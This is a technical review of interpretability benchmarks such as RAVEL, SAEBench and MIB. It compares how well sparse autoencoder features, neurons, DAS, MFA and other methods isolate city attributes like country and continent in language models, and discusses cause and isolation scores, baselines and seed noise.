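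If *s* is the share of city pairs on the same continent, an intervention that changes nothing averages about (1 + *s*)/2 for the continent, since the model answers nearly every question correctly. The neuron mask averages 72%, so doing nothing would match it if *s* were 0.44. With random pairs, *s* could be 0.44 only if the most common continent contained between 44% and 66% of the 40 cities. This is plausible, since names that fit in one GPT-2 token are usually common in English text, which favors American and British cities. But Chaudhary and Geiger don't list the continents of their cities, so *s* is unknown.

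Their graph of scores by layer does include the right comparison for the continent, which is an empty intervention. The graph shows its result as a dotted line for each target, but they don't give the values as numbers. For the country, an empty intervention is too easy to beat, because two cities share a country less often than they share a continent. Full replacement is the better comparison for the country, where it scores about (1 + *s*)/2 by the same mirror argument.

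A mask can be large without being trivial. For the country at layer 1, DAS replaces 76% of its directions, and the model still gives the base city's continent in 93% of cases. The neuron mask looks close to trivial because it is lopsided and the model also gets the second attribute wrong about half the time. The OpenAI SAE's masks are less lopsided. For the country, they replace about 70% of the active coordinates, but the accuracies are nearly the same as for neurons.

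Therefore, although neurons and the OpenAI SAE tie, both may fail to separate the two facts. The results support Chaudhary and Geiger's conclusion that SAEs struggle to reach the neuron baseline, but don't show that either neurons or SAE features separate the facts better than an intervention that isn't designed to separate them.

### How solid the ceiling is

DAS scores more than 20 points above the neurons, which Chaudhary and Geiger take as evidence that GPT-2 small stores the two facts in separate directions. The DAS score falls after layer 7 because information about the city moves to other tokens.

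The test is easier than RAVEL's, though. A flat boundary can almost always separate 40 points in a 768-dimensional space into any two groups, so directions that work for 40 familiar cities may not work for others. Passing an intervention test is harder than fitting a classifier, because the model has to respond correctly to the altered vector, but the random split doesn't rule out directions that work only for these 40 cities. MDAS, which also trains on both requirements, scored well below this level for the country attribute on unfamiliar cities in Llama2-7B.

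The worked examples could also help, because they reveal the question before the city's name appears. DAS might then find directions that separate the two kinds of prompt as well as the two facts. This matters less at layer 1 than at layer 5, because the model has had fewer layers in which to move information between tokens.

### The cost of reconstruction

Even a mask that picks the best available coordinates can't restore what the SAE fails to reconstruct. For the OpenAI and Bloom SAEs, these reconstruction errors account for most of the shortfall in the cause score for country. The table compares the model's accuracy on the country prompts after reconstruction alone with its accuracy after a swap that should change the country.

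| SAE and layer | Reconstruction only | Cause score for country |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, layer 1 | 95 | 95 |
| OpenAI, layer 5 | 88 | 88 |
| Bloom, layer 1 | 56 | 49 |
| Bloom, layer 5 | 77 | 79 |

The Bloom SAE's cause score of 49 at layer 1 is little evidence about its country feature, because reconstruction alone makes the model lose almost half of its correct answers.

The Apollo SAEs don't fit this account at layer 1. The model gives the right country in 67% of cases after reconstruction with the end-to-end SAE, but in 84% after a swap. For the SAE that also trains on later layers, the two figures are 1% and 86%. A swapped vector goes through the same decoder as a reconstructed one, so a mask that replaces most of the active coordinates shouldn't give such higher accuracy. The 1% may be a measurement error and is weak evidence that this SAE destroys the model's knowledge.

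At layer 11, the last layer, every tested SAE preserves 100% of the answers. Even Bloom's does, although its squared error is about 850,000 there, compared with about 550 at layer 1. No later layer uses the city's vector, so a poor reconstruction of it can't change the answer. For the same reason, a feature at layer 11 would get a perfect isolation score despite having no effect on the answer.

At layer 1 the OpenAI SAE preserves 95% of the answers on both sets of prompts, yet its masks get the continent right only about half the time, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the low continent scores. The failure could come from the SAE's coordinates or from the mask, since both are learned. A mask trained on 40 cities may miss a good combination of coordinates. But the same training procedure works when DAS supplies the directions, which suggests that the SAE's coordinates are the problem.

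### How SAEBench uses RAVEL

Karvonen and colleagues adopted the learned mask for SAEBench, which made RAVEL a routine test for new SAE designs. They trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 coordinates) and six levels of sparsity. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens, using residual stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

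The test uses two of RAVEL's five entity types and three attributes for each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. For each attribute, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask over the SAE's coordinates on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation. They then compute the two scores on 3,000 other examples and take their unweighted average. As with MDAS, the training objective closely matches the score.

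Karvonen and colleagues leave out the part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. When they added it back after the swap, as they do for some other tests in the suite, the cause score fell and the average often dropped by about 0.02. This is expected if the leftover part still contains traces of the base entity's value. Leaving it out slightly improves SAEs' scores, but the scores then also depend on how well the SAE rebuilds the vector.

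The reference score of 0.87 comes from training MDAS and MDBM together for ten passes over the training data instead of two, because this method has more parameters to train. Batch size can slightly change the trained mask, so *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the page for the SAE Bench software package, recommends using the same batch size for all SAEs being compared.

### Which SAEs score best

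The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of coordinates that are active at once. Among SAEs with 65,000 coordinates and an L0 between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka design scores best on RAVEL. A Matryoshka SAE learns features at several levels of abstraction at once, so that broad concepts keep their own coordinates as the SAE grows. The ReLU design, the oldest of the seven, scores lowest. Karvonen and colleagues write that the remaining five are often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's tests, and that the advantages of the Matryoshka design may shrink or disappear in smaller SAEs.

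The score also rises with L0. Karvonen and colleagues had not expected RAVEL scores to be higher at values above 400, since researchers usually work with 20 to 200 active coordinates. Above 200, the Matryoshka design often no longer scores highest. The ranking of designs therefore depends on the sparsity used for the comparison, much as the ranking in RAVEL's original comparison depends on the size of each feature.

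Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs score lower on RAVEL because they have to combine several concepts in each active coordinate. Worse reconstruction could also explain the lower scores, since SAEs with a lower L0 rebuild the vector less accurately. Deliberately degrading the reconstruction of an SAE with high L0 would help separate the two explanations, but SAEBench doesn't include such a test. Reconstruction can't fully explain the scores, because Matryoshka SAEs rebuild vectors somewhat less accurately than several designs that they beat on RAVEL.

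*AdaptiveK* (2025) presents an SAE that adapts the number of active coordinates (L0) to the complexity of the input. It reports that some older designs match or exceed its RAVEL average only at an L0 above 1,000. That many active coordinates are difficult for a person to inspect, so a higher score may require giving up the readability that motivates SAEs.

Feature absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues measure separately, may explain the Matryoshka result. If an SAE has a coordinate for India, it can use one fewer active coordinate by switching off the one for Asia on Indian cities, since India already implies Asia. The coordinate for Asia then means "Asia, except India". To move Mumbai to Europe, a mask would have to change the coordinate for India, which would also change the country. Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption, which would explain their lead on the kind of attributes that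 RAVEL pairs.

Evidence from *C²R* counts against absorption as a full explanation. Its training constraint reduces absorption relative to a plain BatchTopK SAE, but the RAVEL average stays about the same. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption further, so the constraint's reduction may have been too small to affect the average.

The encoder could also be at fault. An ordinary SAE chooses the active coordinates in a single step, which is difficult if their directions overlap. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with repeated updates in which overlapping coordinates compete to explain the vector. The resulting method, BeFOND, beats the SAEs it is compared with on RAVEL at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and its score keeps rising up to 524,000 coordinates, while the other scores level off. BeFOND also changes how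 the SAE learns its directions, so this result doesn't show that the encoder was the problem. The paper cites controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) in which a better encoder, applied to directions that an SAE had already learned, failed to recover the missing features.

This is some evidence that the SAE's directions limit its scores. Picking coordinates with a classifier probably lowered them further in RAVEL, but better selection and encoding don't seem to be enough on their own.

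### Cause and isolation within SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues argue against merging SAEBench's eight metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. The same objection applies to averaging cause and isolation. Their paper shows the RAVEL results in graphs and doesn't give separate cause and isolation values in the text, so readers can't recompute the ranking from the paper alone using other weights.

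Later papers report more than the average of the cause and isolation scores. *AdaptiveK* plots the cause score next to the average, and Vafaii and colleagues tabulate cause and isolation separately. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a RAVEL cause score of 0.676 and a "disentangle" score of 0.706 for one public SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The paper's definitions suggest that the disentangle score is the isolation score, measured on the untargeted attribute. If it is instead the average of cause and isolation, the isolation score is 0.736.

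Either way, the cause and isolation scores are close together, whereas RAVEL's original SAE scored 29.2 and 67.9. Training a mask equally for both should produce this balance. The balance also makes the choice of average less important. With scores of 0.676 and 0.736, the harmonic mean is only about 0.001 below the plain average. SAEs could still rank differently on cause than on isolation, since a small difference in their averages may hide larger, opposite differences in the two scores.

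No published result clearly shows that the cause and isolation scores rank the seven designs differently. The cause score is also the noisier of the two reported numbers, and retraining similar SAEs with a new random seed can change which one ranks first. A difference in ranking would therefore have to be large, or appear in several training runs, to be evidence that one design is better at changing an attribute and another is better at leaving other attributes unchanged.

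### What a ranking of SAEs leaves out

A ranking of SAEs against each other can't show that any of them beats neurons. In GPT-2 small, the four SAEs average 73, 59, 54 and 43 for the country at layer 1. If only SAEs were ranked, the OpenAI SAE would look like a major advance over Bloom's. But neurons score 71, so the OpenAI SAE seems to recover what the other SAEs lost relative to neurons.

SAEBench's PCA baseline for RAVEL treats each principal component as a coordinate. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether sparse autoencoders beat neurons, because principal components may separate attributes better or worse than neurons do. The paper describes no neuron baseline for this test, although one would be easy to add by training the same mask on the original activation vector.

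For some of its other tests, SAEBench compares SAEs with neurons or with single coordinates of the residual stream. The SAEs clearly do better when a language model has to describe what activates a coordinate and when a classifier may use only a few coordinates to detect a concept. Neither result shows that SAEs would do better on RAVEL, because a coordinate can be easy to describe and predict a city's continent well even if intervening on it doesn't change the continent alone. Karvonen and colleagues also note that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several tasks in the suite.

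The reference score of 0.87 shows how far an SAE is from the best known result, but not how it compares with neurons. Without a neuron baseline, we can't tell whether an SAE that scores 0.75 has closed most of the gap between neurons and that result, or none of it. MIB compares SAEs with neurons directly and finds no advantage for SAE features, but it scores each with a single accuracy that pools the cause and isolation tests.

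## Benchmarks that pool both tests into one accuracy

The five tasks in MIB's track for causal variables are RAVEL, two-digit arithmetic, working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, simple multiple-choice questions, and grade-school science questions. Cause and isolation scores need an entity with several attributes, which most of these tasks lack. Mueller and colleagues therefore use interchange intervention accuracy, which works for any causal account. It is the share of interventions after which the model's output matches the account's prediction.

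### How one accuracy covers both tests

For RAVEL, the account has three variables: the country, continent and language of a city. With the country as the target, Paris as the base city and Tokyo as the source city, the account predicts "Japan" for a prompt about the country, "Europe" for one about the continent and "French" for one about the language. The country prompt is therefore a cause test, and the other two are isolation tests.

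If *n*₁ base prompts ask for the targeted attribute and *n*₂ ask for another one, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{n_1\,\mathrm{Cause} + n_2\,\mathrm{Iso}}{n_1 + n_2}$$

In MIB's RAVEL data, half of the base prompts ask for the targeted attribute. With *n*₁ = *n*₂, the formula reduces to the plain average of cause and isolation, which is RAVEL's Disentangle score. (RAVEL averages within each untargeted attribute first, so the two agree exactly only if both untargeted attributes have the same number of prompts.)

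Two features that fail in opposite ways can therefore get the same accuracy. Suppose 1,000 interventions target the country, and 500 of them use country prompts. Feature X gives the right answer on 420 of the country prompts and 150 of the other 500, so it copies most of what the vector holds about Tokyo. Feature Y is right on 150 of the country prompts and 420 of the others, so it usually changes nothing. Both are right on 570 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 57%.

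A method with a higher accuracy than another must be ahead on at least one of the two scores, but not necessarily both. At an accuracy of 67%, the cause score could be anywhere from 34 to 100, and at 56% it could be anywhere from 12 to 100. So a method that leads by 11 points in accuracy can still have a lower cause score.

MIB also has only two untargeted attributes per target, so each one makes up a quarter of the accuracy, compared with a tenth of RAVEL's city scores.

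### The RAVEL results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists MIB's baseline scores next to those of later entries. The table shows the baselines for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, in percent. The first number is the mean over layers, and the number in parentheses is the best layer's score.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
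|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Mask over PCA directions | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Full replacement | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

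The three masked methods all use DBM and differ in the coordinates available to the mask, as in Chaudhary and Geiger's comparison on GPT-2 small. The names DAS and DBM don't mean quite the same thing here as in RAVEL's original comparison. MIB supplies 100,000 training examples for this task. If these mix the two kinds of prompt as the test does, DAS and DBM are trained on both requirements, which makes them closer to RAVEL's MDAS and MDBM.

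DAS scores highest on all six variables, both on the mean over layers and at the best layer. Its lead over masked neurons is 4 to 9 points on the layer mean and 2 to 14 points at the best layer, where the smallest lead is for the country variable in Gemma (DAS scores 67 and masked neurons score 65).

### Best layer or average layer

The ranking below first place depends on whether one averages over layers or takes the best layer. On the layer mean, neurons score higher than SAE features on all six variables, but at the best layer, SAE features lead by one point on continent and language in Gemma. For continent in Llama, SAE features score higher than PCA on the layer mean (64 to 62) but lower at the best layer (72 to 74).

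The score at the best layer suits a claim about location better than the mean over layers, because a researcher who localizes the country claims only that some particular place holds it. The mean penalizes a method for failing at layers where there may be nothing to find. It also shrinks the differences between methods, because in late layers replacing the feature at the city's name has little effect on the answer, whichever method picked the feature.

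The best layer's score is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high unless the researcher picks the layer on one set of examples and scores it on another. A mean over layers is less affected by this bias. RAVEL's test set in MIB contains 1,000 examples, so an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Gaps of one or two points in the table are therefore weak evidence whether one reports the best layer or the mean, and the one-point leads of SAE features at Gemma's best layers may well be noise.

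### SAE features and neurons

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features don't improve on neurons, except for the continent variable in Gemma-2. For that variable, SAE features score 72 at the best layer and neurons score 71, but SAE features have the lower mean across layers, at 64 against 66. The language variable in Gemma would also be a one-point exception, with SAE features at 59 and neurons at 58.

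Arad and colleagues list six more comparisons between neurons and SAE features, from arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and these support the general conclusion. Neurons have the higher layer mean in all six. At the best layer, SAE features lead in one, the carried digit in Gemma's arithmetic, by 44 to 43. The largest gap favors neurons. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, Gemma's neurons reach 84 at the best layer and its SAE features reach 65.

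The stronger claim, that SAE features are worse than neurons, holds for only some of the RAVEL variables. At the best layer, neurons lead by 9 points on country in Gemma, and by 8 on continent and 7 on language in Llama. Sampling error would not easily produce gaps that large. In the other three cases, the scores are within 2 points of each other.

These figures partly supply the neuron baseline for RAVEL that SAEBench lacks. But the pooled accuracy doesn't show how the SAE features failed. For the country attribute in Gemma, they could have transferred the country less often than neurons did, or just as often while also changing the language. The first problem would suggest that the mask missed relevant coordinates or that the SAE lost part of the vector. The second would suggest that the SAE's coordinates mix the attributes.

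### When full replacement does as well

Mueller and colleagues also report that replacing the whole vector fails. The layer means mostly support this, since full replacement ranks last on five of the six variables. The exception is the country variable in Gemma, where full replacement ties with SAE features at 49 and beats PCA.

At the best layer, the claim is weaker. On Gemma's country variable, full replacement scores 57, SAE features 56 and PCA 53. Full replacement ties with PCA on Gemma's language variable, and with both PCA and SAE features on Llama's. Averaged over the country and language variables of both models, at each method's best layers, SAE features score 57.3 and full replacement 55.8, so SAE features separate these variables hardly better than full replacement does. PCA averages 55.0, neurons 61.5 and DAS 67.8.

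PCA's score of 53 on the country variable in Gemma is odd, because a mask that selects every principal direction performs a full replacement, which scores 57. If MIB's version of PCA keeps all the directions, training could have produced that mask but produced a worse one. In that case, at least part of PCA's deficit comes from how the mask was trained rather than from the directions themselves.

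Full replacement in an early layer makes the model treat Paris as Tokyo, while in a late layer it has no effect on the answer. In both cases, a model that otherwise answers correctly has an accuracy of about (1 + *s*)/2, as with the trivial interventions on GPT-2 small. Here *s* is the share of city pairs with the same value, averaged over the untargeted attributes for an early layer and measured on the target for a late one. Suppose that a quarter of the pairs share a continent and one in twenty shares a country or a language. When the continent is the target, accuracy is 52.5% in the early layer and 62.5% in the late layer. When the country or the language is the target, it is 57.5% in the early layer and 52.5% in the late layer.

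The best-layer scores of full replacement are close to the higher figure in each case, except for Llama's 53 on the country. Both models score exactly 62 on the continent, which is expected if the score depends on the pairs of cities and not on the model. The sharing rates are assumptions, but the pattern suggests that trivial interventions score about 62 on the continent and 57 on the other two variables. Relative to these baselines, SAE features gain 10 points on the continent in both models, with a best-layer score of 72, but their 56 on Gemma's country is no gain.

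The multiple-choice task shows that full replacement fails only when the vector holds other information that must be preserved. One of the task's two variables is the letter the model is about to answer with. At the best layer, full replacement scores 100 on this variable in Gemma and Llama and 99 in the smaller Qwen-2.5. A late vector at the end of the prompt probably contains little besides that letter, so copying all of it does no harm. Without RAVEL's isolation prompts, full replacement would appear to work just as well on a city's country.

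### Why the country is a hard target

Country has the lowest DAS score on both models. One reason may be that the isolation test counts a new continent as an error even if the model inferred it from the new country. This rule affects the score far more in MIB than in the original benchmark, because continent and language are the only untargeted attributes for a country feature in MIB.

If later layers derived the continent and the language from the country, replacing a clean country feature would produce the same answers as full replacement, giving an accuracy of about 57% under the sharing rates above. The SAE features' scores of 56 and 57 on the country could therefore come from a clean country feature or from one that mixes all three attributes.

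DAS scored only 64 on the country attribute in Llama, so it was unclear whether the model keeps the country separate from the other attributes at all. A later entry reached 79. If both halves of the test use similar pairs of cities, a score of 79 means the model gets both the new country and a randomly chosen old attribute right in at least 58% of cases, compared with a minimum of 28% for DAS. So Llama doesn't always infer the other two attributes from the country, at least when a method chooses the directions to prevent it.

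### The 2025 shared task

That entry came from a 2025 shared task, an open competition that the BlackboxNLP workshop ran on the MIB benchmark. Hirlimann and colleagues entered the causal-variable track with two extensions of DAS.

The first, which Arad and colleagues call the non-linear featurizer, adds a small neural network to the stage at which DAS mixes the base and source features. It computes

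$$h = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat x = \tanh(W_d h)$$

GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The matrices *W*ᵤ and *W*_d are learned. Ordinary DAS takes each direction's value from either the base or the source prompt, while this network can combine several directions. The second entry, the orthogonal featurizer, leaves out the network and only applies tanh to the features.

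The team submitted RAVEL results for Llama-3.1 only.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Orthogonal featurizer | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Non-linear featurizer | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

At the best layer, the orthogonal featurizer scores 6 points higher than DAS on the continent, 15 on the country and 9 on the language. On each variable, its mean score across layers is at least as high as DAS's best-layer score. DAS has served as a ceiling for other methods in several of these comparisons, but these results show that it was too low a ceiling for Llama.

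Arad and colleagues write that both methods improve on DAS across tasks and models, but outside RAVEL the gains are small or absent. On the carried digit in Llama's arithmetic, the orthogonal featurizer averages 53 across layers and DAS averages 54, and both reach 65 at the best layer. On multiple-choice questions, most gains are 1 to 4 points. They also describe the non-linear featurizer as the best performer, but on RAVEL the orthogonal one matches it or leads by a point.

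So the extra network has no visible benefit on RAVEL, and the cause of the improvement is uncertain. Possible causes include the tanh function and the number of directions, because the paper's abstract credits projections that are both low-dimensional and non-linear. The published table has no version of DAS with only one of these changes.

Arad and colleagues caution that flexible featurizers can find variables that aren't in the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that a sufficiently complex featurizer reaches near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models. This objection may apply less to this entry than the entry's name suggests, because the added network is active only during training. If the test then swaps ordinary linear directions, the non-linear step helped the search find better directions without giving the final feature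 more freedom than a DAS feature.

Neither RAVEL score is broken down into cause and isolation. A 15-point gain on the country attribute could come from a 30-point gain in isolation and none in cause, or the reverse. The new methods may have improved on isolation while getting worse on cause, as MDAS did on Llama 2.

### Regions in place of directions

Most of the methods so far describe a hidden vector by its position along the same directions for every input. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), an older statistical model that divides the space into regions and gives each region its own few directions.

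Each region *k* has a center *μₖ* and a matrix *Wₖ* with a small number of local directions, ten in the general-purpose versions that Shafran and colleagues trained. For a vector *x*, the method computes a responsibility *Rₖ*(*x*), the probability that *x* belongs to region *k*, and local coordinates *zₖ*(*x*), which say where in the region it lies. The vector is then approximately

$$x \approx \sum_k R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k z_k(x)\big)$$

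Responsibilities usually concentrate on very few regions, so a vector amounts to a region plus an offset. For example, if the Paris vector lies in one region and the Tokyo vector in another, swapping the two regions' responsibilities subtracts one region's center and adds the other's.

MFA learns the regions without attribute labels by making the observed vectors as probable as possible. For MIB, Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on the benchmark's training split and then used DBM to select coordinates, as for SAE features. The next table shows their accuracies on RAVEL.

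| Variable | PCA | SAE features | MFA | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | **85.7** | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | **69.7** |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | **67.7** |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | **81.6** | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | **69.1** |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | **64.1** |

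Shafran and colleagues report that MFA beats PCA and SAE features by 3 to 16 points, and the table shows gains of 3.9 to 15.7 points. They also report that MFA beats masked neurons in five of six cases, and the exception is the country variable in Gemma, where MFA loses by 5 points.

The claim that MFA also beats DAS on the continent is less secure. MFA leads by only 1.5 points in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama. Shafran and colleagues write that they took the baseline scores from MIB's paper, but several differ by a point or two from those that Arad and colleagues list. Arad and colleagues give DAS 83 on the continent in Llama, which would put it ahead of MFA's 81.6. Shafran and colleagues also scored MFA on the validation split, so its scores and the baselines may come from different examples. The comparisons with neurons are more secure, since MFA still wins five of six with the figures from Arad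 and colleagues.

On Llama, the shared task's entries had already outscored both methods. At its best layer, the orthogonal featurizer leads MFA by about 7 points on the continent, 12 on the language and 16 on the country. The comparison favors the entries because they learn their directions from the answers after a replacement, while MFA uses those answers only to choose among coordinates it already has.

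PCA is probably the fairest comparison for MFA, since neither method uses labels to build its coordinates and the same kind of mask selects from both. MFA scores at least 7 points higher than PCA on all six variables. SAE features are harder to compare with MFA because MFA learned its regions from the benchmark's own prompts, while public SAEs learn from general text. Some of the gap between MFA and SAE features may therefore come from the training data.

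In an ablation on Gemma that let the mask choose only among MFA's centers, accuracy was 86 for the continent, 64 for the language and 59 for the country, almost the same as with the local directions included. This indicates that MFA's advantage on these variables comes from the centers, since knowing which region a city falls in is enough. On multiple-choice questions, however, where the variable is the position of the right answer, the same restriction cut accuracy from 80 to 39.

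This could explain why MFA does best on the continent variable. That variable has only a handful of values, so a few groups of regions can cover them, while separating every country from its neighbors takes many more. Varying the number of regions would test whether the country score rises to match the continent score.

MFA may also avoid a tradeoff seen in SAEs, which tend to become less interpretable as their RAVEL scores rise. In a sample of vectors from general text, Shafran and colleagues judged that interpretable parts made up 96% of MFA's decomposition by size, compared with 29% for public SAEs. However, they tested general-purpose versions of MFA, not the versions that produced the RAVEL scores.

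Like Arad and colleagues, Shafran and colleagues report a single accuracy for each variable in their main results. For entries to MIB's leaderboard, anyone could split this accuracy into cause and isolation scores without new training, because each submission includes the trained featurizer, its inverse and the list of coordinates that carry the variable. They would rerun the interventions on the public test prompts and score the prompts about the targeted attribute separately from the rest.

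## Checks on whether the scores measure localization

Splitting MIB's accuracy into cause and isolation scores would show how a feature fails. But a feature could score well on both without being where the model stores the variable. Real language models have no ground truth to compare against, so researchers have to check the scores indirectly, for example by building data with a known answer or by comparing a method's choice with a random one.

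### Artificial data with a known answer

*A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* presents such data as part of a test for SAEs. The test takes a feature that DAS has found in a model and measures how much of its effect a few coordinates of an existing SAE can reproduce. To choose the coordinates, causal sparse distillation uses the DAS feature as the teacher and searches for a small set that changes the model's answers in the same way.

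In a real model, nobody knows which coordinates are the right ones, so the benchmark includes 16 synthetic cases with a known true set. These cases are hard because they contain distractors, which are coordinates that correlate with the true ones. A version of sparse distillation with an L1 penalty achieves an F1 score of 1.00, meaning that it selects all the true coordinates and no others. DBM fails on this task, as does a comparison of means, which picks the coordinates whose average differs most between two groups of inputs.

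Suppose one SAE coordinate encodes the continent and another responds to rice-growing regions. Both are usually higher for Asian cities, so a comparison of means selects both. If the rice coordinate has no effect on any answer in the test, replacing it changes neither the cause score nor the isolation score. A mask can therefore score well on both and still include the wrong coordinates.

If the rice coordinate does affect another attribute, a mask that includes it lowers the isolation score and makes the SAE look worse than it is. Chaudhary and Geiger, SAEBench and MIB all choose SAE coordinates with a learned mask, so some of the SAEs' failures in those comparisons could come from the mask's choice of coordinates. DAS scores high with the same kind of mask in GPT-2 small, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because DAS can rotate its directions away from a distractor, while an SAE's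 directions are fixed after training. But the synthetic cases come from the same work that proposes sparse distillation, so the method's perfect score on them is only weak evidence about real SAEs.

### Random coordinates that do as well

For real Gemma and Qwen models, the study adds a control that measures how much of the DAS feature's effect the same number of randomly chosen SAE coordinates reproduce. On multiple-choice questions, the selected coordinates reproduce more of the effect than the random ones at some sites in the model. In some RAVEL cases, the random ones reproduce just as much. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, which describes the same method, concludes that reproducing most of the effect isn't by itself evidence of meaningful selection.

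One possible explanation is that each SAE coordinate carries a little of every attribute, so any set of the right size transfers about the same amount. Another is that the measure gives a high score even to an intervention that separates nothing, which could happen if it divides one pooled accuracy by another. For example, on Gemma's country variable in MIB, full replacement scores 57 and DAS scores 67 at its best layer, a ratio of 0.85. Separate cause and isolation scores would help distinguish these explanations, because a random set that leaves the model's output unchanged would have a cause score near zero.

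How much of the effect survives also depends on how the SAE's directions are arranged. Two statistics predict it well. The first is how closely the best-matching SAE directions line up with the DAS feature, and the second is the stable rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the SAE's directions spread over. Together they explain 89% of the variation in held-out cases (95% confidence interval 79% to 95%), or 80% when a whole model is held out at a time. Model size alone has an *R*² of −2.00, so its squared errors are three times those of always guessing the average.

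At one site in a model with 27 billion parameters, DAS works but a small set of SAE coordinates can't reproduce its effect. So a low SAE score there doesn't mean the variable is missing.

These controls cast doubt on claims about particular SAE coordinates, whether the evidence is a cause score, an isolation score or a pooled accuracy. They don't count against the DAS features, which the test takes as given.

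### Repeating the SAEBench measurements

David Chanin's audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, covers six of its metrics, including RAVEL. Chanin reran RAVEL with new random seeds and tracked its scores during SAE training. A third check compares metrics with known answers on synthetic data, but Chanin left RAVEL out because it needs a language model to intervene on and the synthetic data doesn't have one. The audit can therefore establish whether RAVEL's scores are repeatable, but not whether they are correct.

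On two SAEs, the audit's "disentangle" score matches the plain average of the other two scores, so it is RAVEL's usual Disentangle score, even though the appendix describes it differently. The table gives results for a public SAE with 65,000 coordinates on Gemma-2-2B, with the isolation threshold computed from Chanin's formula. The last row comes from a separate experiment on closely related SAEs.

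| | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over five seeds | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 |
| Standard deviation | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Share of variance due to the choice of SAE | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The average of the cause and isolation scores varies far less across seeds than either score does. Its standard deviation is only 0.001, but would be about 0.013 if the random errors in the two scores were independent. So when a new seed raises the cause score, it lowers the isolation score by almost the same amount. Each run seems to end at a different point on the same trade-off between the two. The pattern is weaker on a smaller SAE with 16,000 coordinates, where the standard deviations are 0.008 for cause, 0.011 for isolation and 0.003 for the average.

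Chanin next trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training. The average rose steadily, but the separate cause and isolation scores differed between SAEs no more than they fluctuated between neighboring checkpoints. Chanin recommends reporting the average rather than the separate scores.

This is sensible advice for ranking similar SAEs from a single run, but it is less convincing for claims about localization because the average doesn't show whether a feature changes everything or nothing. The largest differences in RAVEL's original comparison also far exceed this noise. Running more seeds is another option. With five runs per SAE, the smallest reliable difference in the cause score is about 0.03 by Chanin's formula.

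The last row of the table comes from four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three seeds. On the cause score, a different variant won with each seed, which would happen 38% of the time if the rankings were random. On the isolation score, the same variant won all three times. Rankings from different seeds also agreed better on isolation than on the average (mean correlation 0.67 versus 0.20). Three seeds are too few to recommend isolation over the average, but these results don't support treating cause and isolation as equally unreliable.

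The audit also includes a test with broken SAEs. Shuffling the decoder's directions lowered the RAVEL average from 0.697 to 0.290, and random weights gave 0.291. Several other SAEBench metrics didn't change when the decoder was shuffled, because they use only the encoder. RAVEL passes this test, but the test is easy. An unmodified model would score about one half, so a score of 0.29 mostly means that the broken SAE destroyed the model's answers. A harder test would preserve the answers but choose the wrong features. Chanin cites work in which baselines with random features match trained SAEs at causal editing, so random features aren't always this easy to detect.

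Seed noise is therefore a problem for single-run comparisons on the cause score and, to a lesser extent, on the isolation score.

### Success through a dormant direction

Even a perfectly repeatable score can rank the wrong feature highly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a subspace found by training can change a model's behavior by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as an interaction between a part of the vector that later layers ignore and a dormant part that affects behavior but doesn't vary across the model's ordinary inputs.

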